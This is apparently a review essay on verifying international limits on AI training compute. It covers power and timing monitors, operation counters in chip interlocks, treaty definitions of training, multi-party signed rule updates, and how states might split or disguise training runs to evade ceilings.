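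An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. During undeclared non-AI work, which a treaty might allow, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged every window of a run that calculated training updates but discarded them, so no model changed. The verifier would have to ask the prover to explain each alarm. That is easier if the treaty requires the prover to declare all work, because then every unexplained difference is at least a reporting error.

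The monitor also depends on an honest initial recording. Kimpson compares this to the template approach in warhead inspection, where the inspector must know that the reference warhead is real. If the prover trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor may come to treat that training as normal. In one test, about 5% training in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold was enough to hide a difficult case completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work that would have revealed the failure.

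Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recording and spread it over several days, because a monitor using a reference from one short session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The verifier should also occasionally run known training to check that the alarm works. Some of these test cases should closely resemble declared work, since a damaged monitor may still catch obvious training while missing training that is better disguised.

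The experiment covered one small model, with 168 million parameters, on one GPU. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and they did not include the hidden LoRA updates that caused the most trouble in the earlier studies. A commercial data centre would have far more kinds of declared work to record, and some would change whenever the operator updated its software.

### Probes for untrusted chips

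Monitoring is harder still if the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it and has no instrument on the power cable. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried sending the GPU random puzzles and timing its answers. If other work is using the parts of the chip that a puzzle needs, the answer should take longer.

They tried four kinds of puzzle. One requires a large search and a lot of memory. Another is a long chain of calculations that the GPU must do in order. A third uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the circuits that do most of the computation in AI. In the last, the verifier stores random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable times, asks questions that the GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still there.

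The memory test gave the clearest signal. The researchers placed 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and found that answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data had moved to the host computer's memory. This delay exposed a 72-billion-parameter model running on the chip, because the model didn't leave enough room for the data. The test uses little computing power but reserves most of an 80-gigabyte chip's memory, which an honest operator would want for its own models. The other puzzles take up less memory but compete with the honest work for computing power throughout.

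These tests can show that a chip is busy, but not what it is running. The competing workloads in the experiments were language models doing inference, so Rahman and Tajdari overstate the result when they cite it as a way to detect training. Monfared and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work. They also accept that an identical GPU elsewhere could answer the puzzles in place of the inspected one. The tests might help under a treaty that requires certain chips to stay idle, but not under one that allows inference.

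### How much work a power reading can hide

The methods so far try to identify the kind of work. A power meter might also limit the amount, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much hidden work a meter could not rule out if the prover deliberately exploited every uncertainty.

They start from the equation

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

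where overhead is the power that the chip draws even when it isn't calculating. The verifier measures only the total. The prover controls the energy per operation, which depends on the number format, the data, the clock speed and how far the data has to travel. On an Nvidia A100, the most expensive operations in the experiments used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. The verifier can narrow that range by confirming the number format of the declared work.

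The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest declared work could explain, including when that work uses an unusually large amount of energy. A cheating prover can do the declared work with less energy and use the remaining energy for hidden work. The bound uses the following quantities, with values for declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work on the A100. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

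| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses | chosen by the prover |
| r_high | highest energy for one declared operation | 2.19 pJ |
| r_low | lowest energy for one declared operation | 1.10 pJ |
| r_hidden | lowest energy for one hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP | uncertainty about the overhead | 41.2 watts |
| F | peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second |
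| γ | peak speed in the hidden format divided by F | 2 |
| β | most hidden work that the reading can't exclude, as a fraction of what the chip could do at speed F over the same period | the result |

The energy limit on hidden work is

h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP ÷ (r_hidden × F)

The first term is the energy that the prover can save on declared work, converted into hidden operations. The second does the same for the overhead. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so there is a capacity limit:

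(1 − h) × γ

β is the smaller of the two limits.

Suppose a chip can do 12 units of declared work in an hour and the prover declares six, which leaves half the hour free. A hidden format that is twice as fast could fit 12 units into that half-hour, so the capacity limit is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1, or a whole chip's worth of hidden work. The energy limit here is 0.5 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.33. The capacity limit is smaller, so β is 1.

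More declared work gives the prover more energy use in which to hide undeclared work, but less free time to run it. The worst case for the verifier comes when the energy and time limits are equal, at h = 0.42, where β = 1.16. A power reading can therefore fail to rule out an amount of hidden work larger than the chip could do in the whole period in the declared format. This assumes that nobody has forged the meter's readings and that the declared work ran in its declared format.

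The 1.16 figure is an upper bound on the ambiguity, because it gives the prover the best value of every quantity at once, which may be impossible in any real schedule. The researchers also built a cheating run that did the same declared work as an honest run with less energy, and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit operations. This run passed the meter test while hiding work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for this kind of verifier lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

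Training a frontier model in 8-bit arithmetic isn't practical, according to Kimpson and colleagues. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit arithmetic, the ceiling would fall from 1.16 to 0.66. The verifier can also lower the ceiling by learning or assuming more. Each row below assumes 8-bit hidden work again and keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Ceiling on β |
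|---|---|
| The declared work ran, and its number format is known | 1.16 |
| The verifier has rerun the declared work and measured its energy use | 0.34 |
| The hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two pieces of a language model that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was already loaded and running, so its overhead couldn't be that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The ceiling falls to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed and memory use while the declared work ran. No available system gives an outside verifier this information, and without it the ceiling stays near 1 even after re-execution. The 0.34 figure also depends on the verifier's and prover's chips differing little in energy use. The next two rows rest on assumptions about the prover's conduct that the verifier can't confirm with the meter. A prover who found a useful calculation that used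 less energy than the two measured ones could exceed the 0.059 ceiling.

The experiments used A100s and the chips' own energy counters, not an external meter, and the researchers haven't derived a bound for a whole cluster. As a rough illustration, if the fractions carried over to a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s, hidden work could reach the strictest proposed ceiling in about a day with β at 1.16, or about 20 days with β at 0.059. Power readings alone would therefore be weak evidence of compliance, and even the most favourable case would leave room for a violation under a low ceiling.

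### What a single chip can't show

Training can produce a power pattern in a cluster that barely appears on one chip. In a large synchronous training run, the GPUs calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, and their power draw falls during each exchange. On a single A100 with no other GPUs to wait for, the measured power draw rose and fell by only a few watts out of about 370, or 0.4%.

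When N chips are synchronised, their combined rhythm is N times as large as one chip's. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of N. With 10,000 synchronised chips, the rhythm is 10,000 times as large and the fluctuations are 100 times as large, so the rhythm stands out about 100 times more clearly than it would on one chip.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter at the edge of a data centre could detect this rhythm. They simulated the power draw of training and inference and wrote a program to follow the rhythm as it drifted. When the meter took at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

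They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only large variation in the amount of work per step concealed much training. The strongest version hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the program still detected 87% of such runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In an experiment with a small model, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same quality. The extra computation needed for a frontier model is unknown.

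At a facility's power meter, some permitted work, such as processing large batches of documents, may show a rhythm similar to training. A prover could also install batteries that smooth out the power draw the meter records, and many data centres may want such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier could respond by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips. The evidence so far comes from simulated power, and the researchers' model of inference hasn't been checked against real measurements.

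Rules about size also require a view of the whole cluster, because a verifier needs traffic records from all the chips to know how many are working on one job. Cankaya and colleagues also want their gateway to stop a prover from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the cluster, and no monitor on a single accelerator could confirm that this isn't happening.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. Ansari warns that their physical signatures could become harder to separate as the two converge. Reinforcement learning already combines them, since a model generates answers and then learns from its scores on them. Running a finished model for longer can also make it more capable without any training. Ansari sees compute accounting by flexHEG devices as one way to cover inference, which would mean measuring the amount of computation rather than identifying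 its type.

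## Counting training operations against a treaty ceiling

An operation counter doesn't have to recognise training by its power draw, but the parties must first agree on what it should count. A treaty might forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists as the reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its peak speed would reach that ceiling in about 23 days.

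### What the words leave open

The EU has had to settle similar questions for the 10²⁵ threshold in its AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute in either of two ways. The hardware-based method uses

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the chips' peak speed and U the fraction of that speed they achieve on average. The architecture-based method ignores the chips and starts from the model. For many large language models it gives

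C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training run. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations and just break the treaty.

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, training takes about six operations for each weight in the model, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. But chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that instruction as two operations, which matches how peak speed is usually stated. A treaty that counted it as one would allow models nearly twice as large. Some models also use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate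 the total by a factor of 18.

Hardware counters and architecture-based estimates can disagree even when everyone is honest, because chips do work that the estimation formula leaves out. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and chips also multiply by a lot of zeros. A hardware counter would include all this, so a ceiling based on architecture estimates would be stricter than its drafters intended if counters were used to enforce it. A large unexplained gap between the two figures could also reveal undeclared work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests comparing them as one way to verify a declared total.

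**Number formats.** The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switched to 8-bit arithmetic would use up the allowance about twice as fast on the same chips. The parties could weight each operation by its number of bits, or limit the formats directly. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty and verification proposals and found restrictions on operation rates and precision in only two.

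The word "trained" is harder to define. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a stricter standard than the Commission's because they expect developers to exploit exclusions.

| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model before release | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | counts | counts |
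| Generating synthetic data that anyone can download | excluded | excluded, unless the same developer released it recently |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the new one | excluded | counts |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | excluded | counts, with some grey areas in basic research |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | excluded | counts |
| Safety testing that doesn't improve the model | excluded | excluded, if the developer can justify it |

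The teacher exclusion would create a large loophole in a treaty. A state could train a teacher with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then train a second model on its outputs with another 9 × 10²⁵, and neither run would exceed the ceiling. The state would have to count the operations used to generate private training data with the teacher, but not those used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues credit the Commission's June 2025 draft with counting teacher models. The final text, a month later, left them out.

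Several of these exclusions depend on purpose, which a chip can't detect. A failed experiment looks the same as a successful one while it runs, and the same test might measure a model's safety or help its developer improve it. But a chip may be able to trace data and record which operations could have affected the final weights. Erben and colleagues recommend a similar rule, which counts all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's weights unless a specific exclusion applies. A treaty could then require the prover to justify any exclusion, perhaps with the itemised accounts that Casper and colleagues want developers to keep.

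The parties must also decide how accurate the count needs to be. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, which is reasonable for a reporting duty. With the same tolerance in a treaty, a declared total of 9 × 10²⁵ could correspond to a true total of 1.17 × 10²⁶. Either the counter must be more accurate than that, or the verdict must change to "fail" well below the ceiling.

No definition of training will cover everything the treaty's drafters might worry about. Ansari points out that the existing thresholds do not count inference, and gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that does more computation when it answers. A simpler alternative would limit how much computing power each state owns. Baker and colleagues note that verifying such a cap takes only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared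 clusters, with no need to check what the chips do. However, the cap would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

### Four ways to check a workload

Petrie and Aarne consider four ways for a flexHEG device to check whether a workload obeys a rule. The oldest is to keep detailed logs for human auditors. The device takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and stores their hashes. Later, the developer gives the auditors the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how each one led to the next. This is fairly easy to build, but it won't work between rivals because the auditors see the model. Petrie and Aarne suggest releasing the logs only after a delay, or keeping them on site like an aircraft's flight recorder and opening them only after an incident. Either would reduce the exposure, but a state worried about its model being copied may still refuse.

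Automatic scanning leaves the workload unchanged and infers what it is from signs such as power draw and traffic, so it can misclassify workloads. The verifier can later run an improved classifier over old logs to find covert violations it missed. A developer who gets a false alarm could submit a small, harmless program that sets off the same alarm, without revealing the real program. Enforcing a ceiling requires counting training operations as well as recognising training. Clock cycles would give an upper limit on a chip's total operations, but that limit would include all its permitted inference.

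Petrie and Aarne prefer that the developer declare each large operation as the chip performs it. These declarations produce a compute graph, which records each step, such as multiplying two matrices or sending a block of data to another chip, with its inputs and outputs. The developer can also declare the whole graph in advance. The device can then add up the operations before the chip does any work, but this only suits programs whose steps are fixed. DeepSeek-V3's steps aren't fixed, because the data determines which parts of the model handle each token.

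Finally, the hardware might run only programs written in a restricted framework. Developers cannot request a forbidden operation if the framework has no command for it. They also have to enter details such as the model's size anyway. This approach produces few false alarms but forces developers to change how they work, and adapting existing tools such as PyTorch could introduce security flaws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related scheme in which chips run only workloads that the verifier has signed in advance, and estimates that it is two to five years away. The verifier might struggle to judge a workload without substantial access to the prover's algorithms.

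Rice's theorem (1953) states that no general method can decide, for every possible program, a non-trivial question about what the program computes. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. A checker that reads arbitrary code therefore can't always tell in advance whether the code will train a model. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads, which are far more regular than programs in general.

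One can always find out whether a program exceeds the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations by running it until it stops or gets there, so the theorem doesn't rule out a check. But there is no general shortcut, and a check that takes 10²⁶ operations is useless. Logging avoids the need for prediction, because the device records the operations the chip has performed and adds them up. The verdict then comes during or after the run, and is only as reliable as the log.

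The guarantee processor can test the log with little computation by recomputing randomly chosen parts of declared operations. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, for example, takes a trillion multiplications and produces 100 million entries, but recomputing one entry takes only 10,000 multiplications. If the chip had done a different calculation, most entries would probably be wrong, so checking a few would expose it.

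This confirms the operations that the prover declares, but a prover trying to stay under a ceiling would prefer to leave some out. The declarations must therefore account for every change to the chip's memory, so that any unexplained change to the weights would reveal an omission. Petrie and Aarne don't know how difficult it would be to fake the whole graph if the prover could falsify the device's readings of memory but not the network traffic. Timing the checks is also an open problem, because modern chips overlap many operations to save time, and a badly timed check could miss a change or slow the chip down.

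All this needs a common notation for workloads. The closest thing to a machine-readable compute rule in these proposals is the description language that Petrie and Aarne want to build. It would have to be specific enough for a device to check each operation, but not so flexible that nobody could analyse the result. They estimate that the language and its checking system would take 20 person-years, and tools to translate existing chip programs into it another four. PyTorch and several other frameworks already represent models as graphs, which would be a starting point. Basic checks, such as counting the operations behind an output, might take four more person-years, and recognising methods such as reinforcement learning at least ten. The language would only describe what the chips did, so treaty negotiators would still have to turn the ceiling and its exclusions into a program that reads the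 description.

### A counter that spans the cluster

A single H100 running at peak speed would need more than 3,000 years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, so the counter must combine the work of thousands of chips. It must do this without a central log that grows by a gigabyte a second. Petrie and Aarne propose a counter that runs in each accelerator's interlock, the component that all its traffic passes through. Each interlock keeps a short list of the chips whose work could have affected its data, with an operation count for each.

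The procedure has four steps.

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The interlock generates a new random session identity for the accelerator and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its entire list in front of the message.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are new to its own list. For a chip that it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

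The number of operations used to produce any piece of data is the sum of the list. Clearing the memory in the first step ensures that nothing from an earlier job remains when the count resets to zero.

Giving each interlock a single running total would count some work twice, although it would be simpler. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but A's interlock would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000.

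| Event | Running total on A | Running total on B | List on A | List on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 | 0 | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | 2,000 | 2,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | 2,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | 5,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

With a single total, A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000, although B's 3,000 already includes A's 2,000. The error would grow quickly in real training, where chips exchange results constantly. If two chips with equal totals add each other's figure at every exchange, both totals double each time. Starting at 10¹⁵, about one second's work for an H100, they would pass 10²⁶ after 37 exchanges, and an honest prover would fail within minutes.

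Keeping the higher count works because a chip's count never falls during a session, so the higher count is always the later one and includes everything in the earlier one. A message that arrives late therefore does no harm. An interlock may not have a current count for every other chip, but with one exception, it has a count of all their work that could have reached its own data.

The accelerator could keep calculating while it sends a long message and include later results at the end. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to its own count when the message starts, and stops the transmission if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. Incoming data waits until the outgoing message has finished. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't accumulate, because the receiver keeps the highest figure instead of adding successive ones.

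Each entry in the list takes about 28 bytes, 16 for the session identity and 12 for the count. Twelve bytes can store numbers up to about 8 × 10²⁸, well above the ceiling. A million entries would take 28 megabytes, or roughly 30 in Petrie and Aarne's estimate. They consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another. The list's size would matter more for short messages, since a one-megabyte message would carry a list 30 times its own size. They suggest that devices partway through the network could combine the counts of whole groups.

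Restarts would also lengthen the list. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,000 H100s and stopped 466 times. If every chip took a new identity after each interruption, the list would reach about 7.5 million entries and take up 210 megabytes. If only the failed chip did, the list would have fewer than 17,000 entries. A treaty's rules on repairs would therefore affect how much work the counting takes.

The list misses work that never leads to a message. If 100 accelerators each generate one piece of synthetic data and only the best ten send theirs on, the final list has entries for those ten, while the Commission's rule would count all 100. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this gap, and a prover could exploit it by giving speculative work to chips that send a message only if the work succeeds. A treaty could require every chip in the cluster to submit its list before the verdict, but that would count unrelated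 jobs on the same machines against an honest prover. Unrelated work can also be counted on a single chip. An accelerator that served customers for a month and then joined a training run without a reset would add the whole month's operations to the total.

Data from outside the cluster could also hide the results of an earlier run, so the interlock records the hash and size of all incoming data. The counter's main weakness is still that a prover can split a run between sessions, sites or companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that halt a run at its limit, and it also lists task splitting as a remaining way to evade them.

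The design also assumes that each interlock has a count of its own accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne say the count could come from performance counters, the code the chip runs or a power-based estimate. None of these is secure yet. The H100 already has a counter for floating-point operations, but Ansari considers such counters the weakest option against a determined adversary, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. He also describes a design by James Petrie that scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which deducts the chip's work from an authorised allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but no single tamper-proof boundary would protect them.

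When data leaves the cluster, the device can attach a signed certificate with the full list, which is useful if the developer later merges two models. Suppose two teams start from the same base model, which took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and each adds 3 × 10²⁵ on different chips. Each model's total is 9 × 10²⁵. Adding the totals would give 1.8 × 10²⁶, which wrongly counts the base twice. The lists identify the shared base, so it can be counted once, giving 1.2 × 10²⁶ for the merged model. That breaks the ceiling, although neither model did so alone. In a design that enforces the rule, Petrie and colleagues would have the guarantee processor block the merge. In a verification system, the device would only issue a fail. A rival should receive only the verdict, because the list reveals how many chips the developer used and how heavily it used them.

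### Changing the rule

The program will need changes after the treaty starts, because of errors in the code, new training methods or a ceiling that no longer makes sense. Ansari says the compute used for frontier training has been doubling about every six months, and Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds quarterly or twice a year. Anyone who could change the program without others' approval could make it pass everything, or fail a rival. Petrie and Aarne would therefore store the public keys of n parties in each device and make it accept an update only if at least k of those parties have signed it. The device computes the update's hash, ignores signatures from unknown parties, counts each party only once and checks each signature against the signer's stored key. Once it finds k valid signatures, it installs the update.

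Choosing k is a political compromise because a high k makes it difficult for a few parties to capture the system but easy for a few to block a change. If any k of the n parties can pass an update, any n − k + 1 can block one by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too few. With seven parties and k = 5, two refusals still leave five signatures, which is enough to pass the update.

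| Signatures needed, out of seven | Parties that can force a change | Parties that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie mostly analyse the last row, in which every approver must agree and the approvers are a few major states or blocs. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Unanimity protects each party against rules aimed at it, such as one that slowed a type of chip used mainly in one country. But negotiations take longer, and the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. One lost key or one hostile government would also block every change to the program, including fixes for security flaws.

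Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto even under majority voting, perhaps through extra votes. One argument against a veto is that a supermajority able to overrule one state might stop that state from gaining too much power. States might accept this if no state knew which of them would be overruled, but the United States and China would have a fair idea.

The parties can set a different k for each kind of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a smaller majority for changing a parameter within an agreed range and a larger one for replacing the program. With seven parties, four signatures might be enough to move the ceiling within the range 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, while a new definition of training would need six. Some updates could change who the signatories are or how many must sign, so these should need at least as many signatures as any other.

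**Getting devices to update.** If the system only issues verdicts, the owner can decide when to install an update, because each verdict names the checker's version and the verifier can reject verdicts from an old version after an agreed date. Enforcement needs a stricter mechanism, since the owner could otherwise keep using an old rule that allowed more. Aarne and Petrie would give each version a limited lifetime, such as three months, after which the chip locks unless it receives a new version. The owner can deliver updates to chips that aren't connected to the internet.

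Expiry also lets any approver threaten to shut down every chip in the system by refusing to sign. The proposed remedy is to let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current version. But some approvers might then agree to a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old one for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping the approvers' signing keys inside guarantee processors that number every signature and will not sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

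They also consider a ratchet, which would only let the rules become more permissive, so that nobody has to fear a stricter update later. This suits a treaty that starts by banning nearly all large workloads and then adds exceptions. It would not suit a 10²⁶-operation ceiling, because the parties would probably want to lower it as algorithms improve.

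## Training runs split across time, sites and companies

A training project can break the treaty even if every counter is accurate and every verdict is genuine. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, saves the weights and continues at another company's data centre with a further 9 × 10²⁵. Both sites truthfully report a pass, but the finished model took 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. This happens because each verdict covers one session, while the drafters meant to limit the total for a model. To add up the sessions, a verifier can track either the customer or the data.

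### Following the customer

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or altering work to avoid a rule. They borrow it from finance, where structuring means breaking up a large payment so that no part reaches the size that banks must report. They consider cloud computing, where developers rent chips from a host company. A developer might split a training run into pieces that run one after another, or side by side while exchanging updates, or might disguise training as other work.

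They argue that hosts could detect all of this. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier training run, and that these hosts can measure each job without reading its code or data, know who their customers are, and share reports on large jobs with one another or with a regulator. They also assume that developers want a new model within about 18 months, so a scheme that stretched a split run to three years or more would be "effectively safe" because the frontier would have advanced by then.

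The host first compares each job with three limits, on total operations, operations per second and traffic between machines. It labels a job as training if the customer declares it as such or it exceeds all three limits, and as potential training if it exceeds one or two. For a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist would set the limit on a single job's operations at 10²⁴, since many small jobs can add up to a large one. The scheme then totals each customer's suspect jobs over every possible period, adding parallel jobs together if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, an inspector investigates. As published, the procedure covers only jobs that are running or booked, so hosts would also have to keep records of finished ones.

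Seferis and Fist point out that a disguise can add fake activity but can't remove the arithmetic that training needs, so a large enough run stays above the limits however it is disguised. This is a good argument, but the limits would also catch many customers who aren't training large models. Forcing a run of 10²⁶ operations to take three years requires a speed limit of about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is roughly 1,000 H100s at peak. Every customer with more chips than that would face inspection, including companies that only use them to answer users' questions. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, but far more companies can rent 1,000 chips.

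A host could spare those customers by recognising inference, but the scheme would then depend on a classifier. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence fails completely if customers can disguise training from their host, and their own classifier caught less than half of one kind of disguised training.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge one failure case, in which the parallel pieces can train almost independently, exchanging hardly any data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models training across many small sites and finds that it could exceed the proposed ceilings. The paper recommends registering clusters by memory as well as computing power, tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and examining financial records.

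US law doesn't yet support the scheme. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that US cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. According to Erben and colleagues, the revoked US executive order included a limited version of this duty, requiring providers to identify foreigners training highly capable models. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a bill, known as RASA, that would extend export controls to remote use of chips. Providers might then have to check that buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence. These checks would identify customers, but adding up their training runs would need a further rule. The argument for leaving cloud access alone is that it protects American market share and lets Washington see what Chinese technology companies are doing.

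A treaty creates a harder problem, because the host may not be independent. Erben and colleagues note that a host's records are weaker evidence if the host and the developer are closely integrated or are the same company. A state could also direct several companies that look like unrelated customers. The verifier could add up all the training in a country, but honest competitors would then share one limit. Twelve companies that each trained a separate model with 10²⁵ operations would together exceed a limit of 10²⁶.

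### Following the data

The flexHEG design does not need to determine who owns a job. Each session starts with empty memory, so an earlier run can contribute to it only through data brought in from outside. Petrie and Aarne treat any unexplained incoming data as a possible product of uncounted computation.

Data from another flexHEG cluster can arrive with a certificate, a signed list of the operations used to produce it. In the opening example, the second site would add the first site's list to its own, so its count would start at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and reach the ceiling after 10²⁵ more. Certificates would also help honest developers, whose clusters normally reload their last saved weights after a hardware failure. Without a certificate on the saved file, the device couldn't distinguish an honest restart from the continuation of a hidden run.

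Text from books or websites has no such list. For this text, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect the data, perhaps by checking the sources of random samples, and sign a statement that people produced it. The statement would include the data's hash, so the verifier can later match it to the hashes the interlock recorded.

Random sampling could work well for finding a model hidden in training data. A training set of 17 trillion tokens takes up about 70 terabytes at four bytes per token. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would make up about 1.4% of that, so a random sample of 300 pieces would miss it with probability 0.986³⁰⁰, or about 1.5%. This assumes the auditor would recognise the weights on seeing them.

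The audit would require an honest developer to give up some secrecy and some choice of data. The auditor would read a collection that the developer may regard as a trade secret. Developers also train on text that other models wrote, which no auditor could honestly certify as human. Such text would need a certificate from the chips that generated it, which older chips couldn't issue.

Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of data to enter without explanation, as long as the device logged the running total. The allowance would be hard to set for a service used by the public. If 100 million people each sent one two-kilobyte message a day, the service would take in a terabyte in five days, the size of the trillion-weight model. A treaty could limit the count to data later used to change a model's weights, but the device would then have to trace each message through the system.

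### Making old results wait

The rule could require unexplained data to be old instead of audited. The owner registers the data's hash with an auditor or on a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to rewrite. The interlock admits the data only when the hash has been on record for, say, three months. Weights from a run that ended yesterday can't have a three-month-old hash, so anyone who wants to continue that run has to wait.

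In Petrie and Aarne's example, the device stops every run at 10²⁶ operations and a developer wants to reach 10²⁷. They count ten restarts and at least 30 months. But the first run isn't a restart, so ten runs have nine gaps between them, and the waiting comes to 27 months. The full time is

T = n × t + (n − 1) × d

where n is the number of runs, t the length of each run and d the delay. For 100,000 H100s at half their peak speed, t is 23 days.

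| Final total | Runs | Gaps | Waiting | Total time with the delay | Total time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 1 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 | 4 | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 10²⁷ | 10 | 9 | 27 months | 35 months | 8 months |

The delay works well against a tenfold violation, since 35 months is almost the three years that Seferis and Fist consider effectively safe. They also cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 8 × 10²⁵ after 27 months, so an honest developer could build it in one permitted run. The violator's later runs would also benefit from the better algorithms. The delay achieves much less against a modest violation, because a developer could reach twice the ceiling in four and a half months and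 use the chips for other work during the wait.

Runs at several sites at once need a much shorter delay. Holding outside data for even a few seconds could slow a joint run considerably, though less if the sites rarely communicate. The interlock could impose this delay itself if it had enough memory to store the incoming data.

The months-long delay would most affect developers who need recent material. A company that wanted to adapt a newly released open model, or train on last week's news, would have to wait or pay for an audit. Registering hashes early would help, because the delay runs from registration rather than first use. The publisher of an open model could register its hash before release. The short delay would mainly affect live services, whose users would notice several extra seconds before each answer, so small messages would probably need an exemption.

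### Work outside the ceiling

Some ways of making a model more capable use few of the operations that a training ceiling counts. One is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a teacher model. Erben and colleagues would count the operations the teacher performs while it guides the new model, but not the teacher's own training. The developer may be unable to count even those operations if the teacher belongs to another company and can be queried only over the internet.

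The obvious remedy is for a distilled model to inherit its teacher's compute total. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), reads the EU guidelines in roughly this way for deciding whether a smaller version of a model still counts as general-purpose. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's exclusion of teacher models from its compute count, so treaty drafters would need to state the rule explicitly. Inheritance would be harsh on small developers, because a modest model that learned from a teacher with a total of 9 × 10²⁵ operations would start with 90% of its allowance used. Counting only a share of the teacher's total would be fairer, but Erben and colleagues know of no reliable way to convert a gain in capability into a number of operations.

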